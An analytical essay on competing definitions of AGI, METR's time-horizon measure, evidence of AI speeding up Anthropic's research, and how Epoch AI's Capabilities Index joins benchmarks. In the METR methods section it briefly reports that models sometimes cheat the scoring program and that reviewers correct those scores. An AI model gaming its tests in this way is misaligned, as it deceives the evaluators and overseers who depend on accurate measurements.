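OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that beats people at most economically valuable work. Besides its 41.4% on AutomationBench, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents, according to AGI Society. Neither benchmark measures the whole economy, but a system that already beat people at most paid work would score higher. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI itself could change the standard. If it made translation almost free, translation would make up less of the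 economy, and the definition would give more weight to work that AI still does badly.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades breadth and performance separately. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives Deep Blue as an example of a narrow but strong system, and the early language model GPT-2 as a perhaps general but weak one. A general system counts as "Emerging AGI" if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it performs at the median of skilled adults, and "Expert" if it performs at their 90th percentile. Astra easily reaches "Emerging", the lowest level, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Ranking it higher would require comparing it with skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Google DeepMind has also proposed a cognitive profile, which describes a system's strengths and weaknesses in separate mental abilities instead of giving a single verdict.

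Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the distinction may depend on whether notes count as memory, because a system that cannot store new memories loses a tenth of the total score. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, however, Brockman considers it a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. One reader of Ruthenis's essay predicted in 2023 that language models would become weakly general by searching the web, experimenting and saving what they learned.

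The table applies each definition to Astra. Apart from ARC Prize's, the verdicts are inferences from the published results.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Probably not AGI | Which work counts, and how well benchmarks represent it |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not claimed to be AGI | Skills outside puzzle games, and whether cost counts |
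| Google DeepMind's levels | At the lowest level, matching an unskilled person across many tasks | At least Emerging AGI | Comparisons with skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The range of abilities of a well-educated adult | Not AGI if it lacks lasting memory | Whether saved notes count as memory |

### The claims of autumn 2026

The public argument began when OpenAI announced Astra at the start of September. According to Information Age, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also admitted that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, and that this had not happened.

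Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way.

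Huang had made a similar claim earlier in the year, and that time he gave a definition. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at 0%. Marcus would be unlikely to dispute that figure, so their disagreement here may have been mostly about what to call AI's abilities.

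Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he has also suggested that it is "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with him about the term but told Information Age that it mattered to OpenAI, because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

AGI Society took a more systematic approach by comparing Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. They range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, to Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do the jobs people are paid for. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had tested Astra itself on some of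 the other proposed abilities.

The comparison also reveals a common mistake, crediting one system with another's achievements. A few days after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra is AGI, though it does show what OpenAI can build.

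Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed a test of ten very different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues before turning to the ten tasks, and because several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. As in Ruthenis's dilemma, passing such a hard test would be convincing, but a weak AGI would fail it, as most people would.

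### Which disagreements evidence could settle

These disputes can be sorted by whether they would continue if both sides accepted a single definition. The argument between Huang and Marcus might not. Whether notes count as memory is also partly a question of definition, but it is partly factual too, because researchers can test whether notes do what memory does for people. In the *Continual-ARC* experiments, a small example of such a test, an agent's saved experience helped it with tasks it had seen before but not with new ones.

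Other disputes are about facts. Walsh said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. People can check this, and the failures of frontier models at moving objects and using tools suggest that he is right if physical tasks count. Brockman said that instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written for earlier models make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself. This would be useful evidence of generality if OpenAI published the comparison.

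Economists have suggested a test that doesn't require a definition of AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports their argument that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should rise. The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer soon will save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. The test measures what investors expect from AI, so it is weak evidence of how general a system is. A weak AGI that cost more than the workers it could replace might not move interest rates.

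Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same definition and test scores. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a system must reach its answers by the right kind of process. Someone who cares only about results will reject that requirement, and no further behavioural test will change either side's mind.

*Where the definition is about behaviour*, testers can at least make preparation harder. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs any task they like and reveals it only when the test begins. This prevents developers from training on the task itself, but the test doesn't show how close the task is to something the system has already practised, so Ruthenis's objection would still apply to a pass.

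### Jagged AGI

It is easier to judge how close a system is to AGI once the definition is fixed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, asks whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His answer is "almost". He calls the model a "Jagged AGI" because it is at expert level in many areas but still falls well behind people in others.

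He based this on several projects. In one, he asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable learned how to light the keys and detect movements of the knob by studying the code of two existing apps for the keyboard. It then wrote six games that worked at the first attempt. The goal was probably new, but reading code and writing simple games are very familiar tasks for a language model, so interpolation could explain this success.

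Next, Mollick told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the experiment before Fable could try to run the business, so it shows only that Fable can plan one. He stopped partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor value.

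Fable's weakness was clearest when Mollick asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was accurate and joyless, and its second was a childish game. It also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't notice any of them on its own.

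This resembles the gap between checkable tasks and judgement in the research benchmarks. Mollick isn't sure whether the model lacks taste, its taste differs from his, or his instructions were too vague. Judges who did not know which versions were Fable's could help distinguish these explanations. Few people can repeat his tests, though. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found them convincing but could not afford to run the model for more than a few minutes at a time.

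Mollick had already used the label in April 2025, when he described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that time, people often needed expertise to work out where they could trust AI. By November 2026, he was writing that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. The models had improved enormously in those 19 months and he was still using the same label, so a label like this cannot measure how fast AI is advancing.

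## Measuring the speed of progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours and minutes, so unlike a label such as "Jagged AGI", it can show how much a model has improved. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure.

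### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Lee (2026) gives examples in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest, such as a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

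METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It averages the successful times with the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in its 2026 set and used an expert's estimate instead.

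Next, the model attempts each task six times in a harness. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic success curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. This is the item-response model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, e^(−β).

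GPT-5 makes a good worked example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's original estimates, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. That makes β about 0.565, and each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. The curve then gives these predictions:

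| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 84% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 34 minutes | 76% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. Tasks must be less than a fifth as long for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. If the curve were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be 59 minutes instead of 25. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap across models, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

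Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean people can safely leave two-hour tasks to the model. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is much more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

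The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work without help. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who already knows the code.

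### Doubling times and yearly growth

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers usually describe their growth by a doubling time. If horizons double every d months, they grow each year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold a year, and those that double every four months grow 8-fold. Over three years, the first rate multiplies horizons by 35 and the second by 512.

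In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was 61 times as long as GPT-4's on the enlarged set, up from 26 times on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but the change shows how much the measured speed of progress can depend on the choice of tasks.

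The table shows METR's doubling times for both sets of tasks, with the yearly growth that each implies.

| Models included | Original tasks | Growth per year | New tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 197 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

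The starting year affects the estimate even more than the choice of tasks. Recent growth looks faster, but the later periods include fewer models, so one unusual release can change the estimate more. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets.

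### When a model solves the longest tasks

METR cannot place a model's 50% point without some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals over 14 months of growth if horizons double every four months.

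METR had few long tasks that could help narrow the range. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. Joel Becker of METR recalled the estimate as about 14.5 hours and told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to something like eight or 20 hours.

When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR's estimates instead spread apart when it runs out of hard enough tasks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours, so the chart appeared to show a sudden acceleration. Lee concluded that it was impossible to say whether the acceleration was real.

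The problem soon got worse. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, even with some of its hardest tasks. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one demanding task, training a small language model quickly. Such judgements are harder for outsiders to check than a score on a large set of tasks.

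Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which would take 3,200 hours and, by its estimate, cost more than a million dollars. Those hours would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, so the higher figure assumes very well-paid specialists.

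In METR's update of 20 November 2026, whose title ends with "and are getting harder to measure", Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, and included a separate capability index, the MCI, alongside time horizons. Newsroom America reports that the human times for the longer tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

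The new figures fit the old ones reasonably well. If a working week is 40 hours, the best horizon grew from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling every four months. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was only 2.4 months, and if it was 66 hours, the best horizon got shorter. The two estimates also come from different sets of tasks. The long-run trend is much better supported than any claim about growth over a few months.

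Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. So the reported working week is near the top of the range she expected.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the data, which can rise steeply in some places and stay level in others. One of their statistical models also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

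They found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person over most of the range, but is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

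Suppose, as an extreme case, that every task between 2 and 30 minutes were equally difficult. A model that solved 49% of them would have a horizon of less than 2 minutes, while one that solved 51% would have a horizon of more than 30, so an improvement of two percentage points would look like a fifteenfold jump.

To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. Their two statistical models predicted better than the usual straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The estimates for the strongest AI models hardly changed.

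The flat stretch does not undermine METR's overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and once rescaled, their estimates almost exactly matched METR's chart. METR's straight-line formula uses a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has a limited effect on it. The chart may therefore be a better guide to how models' abilities compare than to the exact number of minutes each can handle.

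The match also shows that the trend is exponential as much because of the unit as because of the progress. In this model, ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals means that ability rises linearly. Someone who cares about replacing human labour may have good reason to count in hours, but an exponential rise in hours doesn't prove that the underlying ability is growing exponentially.

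Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than those in their data, which go up to about 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off beyond that point, a modest improvement in models could lengthen horizons from a week to several months. If difficulty rose steeply, horizons could stall while models kept getting better.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times that METR uses. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from an estimate. METR also leaves out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, the recorded time is two hours, which makes the task look easier than it was for the group.

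Counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. People also differ greatly in speed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between them would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

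Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between models unchanged. Growth from one hour to eight is three doublings, and it is still three if the true figures are 2.3 and 18.4 hours.

An error that differed between short and long tasks would be more serious. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the rest. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

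### From software to other work

A 2025 METR study also estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks in other areas, including scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons generally grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling in software, according to METR's summary. Their lengths varied widely, however, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two areas double every seven months but start a hundred times shorter in one, that area will stay almost seven doublings, or nearly four years, behind the other.

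In some areas, human time may not be a useful scale. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success when models had to understand videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of paid work. Where the relationship is weak, the success curve is almost flat, so a small improvement can produce a huge change in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different scale, which is plausible because people easily do things that robots fail at.

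Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that models did much worse on less structured tasks. METR later found that performance also fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

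The largest reported gap is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Another comparison puts the extrapolated horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would be about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted.

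These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam compares internal results with an extrapolation, not with METR's own measurements of the same models. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the AI lacks a password or the request makes no sense. A few such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon without any change in the model. If 15% of tasks were impossible whatever their length, a model would have to solve 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would reduce the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five.

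Still, employers also have to deal with impossible and badly explained tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A doubling time measured on software tasks is therefore good evidence about well-specified software work, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs.

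### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Another way to study the speed of progress is to look inside a company that builds AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much Anthropic's models are speeding up its research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and interviews with staff.

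METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times for that figure, and reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The published estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

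A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic already has. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Outsiders can't check the most important steps in the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted. Comparing two periods isn't enough to show that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic may also have gained computing power, staff or better ideas. METR says that much of the redacted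 evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The choice of baseline matters as well, because a slower earlier period would make the same recent progress look like a bigger acceleration. Cotra describes the baseline as the 12 months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz gives March 2024 to October 2025. The result also depends on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed.

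Cotra argues that if METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, because models improve partly through better methods and partly through more computing power for training. If methods normally supply 60% of progress and computing power 40%, then doubling the total from 100 to 200 with no extra growth in computing power would require the contribution from methods to rise from 60 to 160, or 2.7 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

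Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, making discoveries two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

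The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Tripling the speed of discovery would need 4.3 times as much labour if labour had three times the weight of computing power, but 81 times as much if the weights were reversed. Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR survey of 349 technical workers, most of them presumably outside Anthropic, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gave reasons to doubt even this estimate.

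An experiment is a better way to measure the benefit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps a researcher compared with having no AI. It was also a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

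METR's finding about Anthropic covers more of the research process, but it depends on how the index converts benchmark scores into points. Progress "twice as fast" means that Anthropic's models gained about twice as many points in the same time, but they may not have improved twice as much.

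## Measuring the speed of progress by combining benchmarks

METR's finding about Anthropic depends on points in an internal index adapted from Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, but the ECI combines many of them into one long scale, so researchers can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

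### How the index joins old and new tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It resembles the item-response model, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when C equals D. A program estimates every C, D and α together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all the possible pairs.

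The gaps do not matter as long as some models link the old tests to the new ones. Suppose that α is 1 for three tests and that two models have these scores:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 12% | Not taken |
| Newer model | Not taken | 88% | 50% |

The older model's capability equals the difficulty of test A and is two units below that of test B. The newer model's capability is two units above the difficulty of test B and equals that of test C. The newer model is therefore four units above the older one, and the equation predicts that the older one would score about 2% on test C. Without test B, the gap between the models could be any size.

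In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs much more overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark best separates models.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 5 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index, which Epoch AI's *Overview* says draws on 41 benchmarks, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

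Slopes vary widely between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a large jump in score can therefore come from a modest rise in the index.

### Scores and speed

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places.

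Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also found that from September 2024, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best other models gained 6. Progress may therefore have sped up because reasoning models took the lead from a kind of model that was improving more slowly, rather than because one kind of model began to improve faster.

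The evidence for the acceleration is decent but not conclusive. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it produced false detections 38% of the time on average. Their threshold for detecting an acceleration was a doubling, and the increase in the real data was just below that, at 1.95 times. But Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined, so the result doesn't depend on the ECI alone.

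The scores above show little sign of a second acceleration. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 points, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, which is again a rise of about 15 points a year. METR found that Anthropic's models had begun to improve twice as fast, but it included unreleased models, so both results can be right.

### Why one number fits so well

Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others, so a single number for each model can be useful. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

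Part of the correlation between benchmark scores probably comes from time, though a general ability that helps models with everything would also produce one. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Similarly, newer models have usually had more computation, more data and more practice tasks in every subject, so their scores on unrelated benchmarks would rise together even if each gain had a separate cause. Correlations among models released within a few months would be better evidence of a shared ability.

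The index's errors also tend to differ by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI studied this in 2025 using principal component analysis, as Ho and colleagues report. The technique finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then a second combination that explains as much of the remaining variation as possible. These two explained most of the variation. The first was roughly what the ECI measures. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it separated models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models, from models with the reverse profile.

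A similar pattern was still visible in 2026. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, three points above Astra, although its general score was two points lower. A company using the general score to choose between them for writing code would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

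A second number would not measure abilities that the benchmarks don't test. Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index, even though the models would be the same. Statistical methods cannot solve this old problem of how to weight tasks.

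### What fixes the scale

If three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady. Replacing each score s with 2^(s−1) gives 1, 2 and 4. The models are in the same order, but the second year's gain is now twice the first year's, so progress appears to be accelerating. Another change that preserves the order could give 1, 2 and 2.5, and progress would appear to be slowing.

Epoch AI accepts that a score or a slope means nothing in isolation, but holds that a change in slope does show faster or slower progress. This is true only if the whole scale must be shifted or stretched evenly. If one part can be stretched more than another, scores that rose steadily from 1 to 2 to 3 could be relabelled 1, 2 and 4, and the same progress would look like acceleration.

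The equation assumes a logistic curve, which prevents the index from being stretched unevenly. On a given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. Defining equal steps this way is a convention, because a different S-shaped curve would imply a different spacing.

The data provide only a weak check on this choice. A poor spacing should fit the scores less well, but each benchmark has its own slope, which can compensate. Suppose we halved every step above the level that the best models had reached in April 2024. Growth after that date would fall from 15 points a year to 7.5, and the acceleration would disappear. But for any benchmark that separates models only above that level, doubling the slope would give exactly the same predictions as before. We could detect the change only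 with benchmarks that cover abilities both above and below that level.

Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between, because the two liquids expand differently. Physicists resolved this by using thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any particular liquid. The ECI's two fixed points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but we have no comparable theory of intelligence to determine the spacing between scores.

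Without such a theory, the best scale depends on the question. An employer may want to measure progress in hours of human work. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of 15 points a year would mean an eightfold increase in the time horizon each year. Someone planning a data centre may prefer to measure progress in computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

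Some findings don't depend on how far apart a scale places the models. Any scale that ranks the models in the same order gives the same date for when a model first reached a given level, and the same number of months by which one developer trails another. If that lag shrinks from twelve months to six, the trailing developer has caught up by six months, whichever of these scales we use.

### The top of the index and an employee's work

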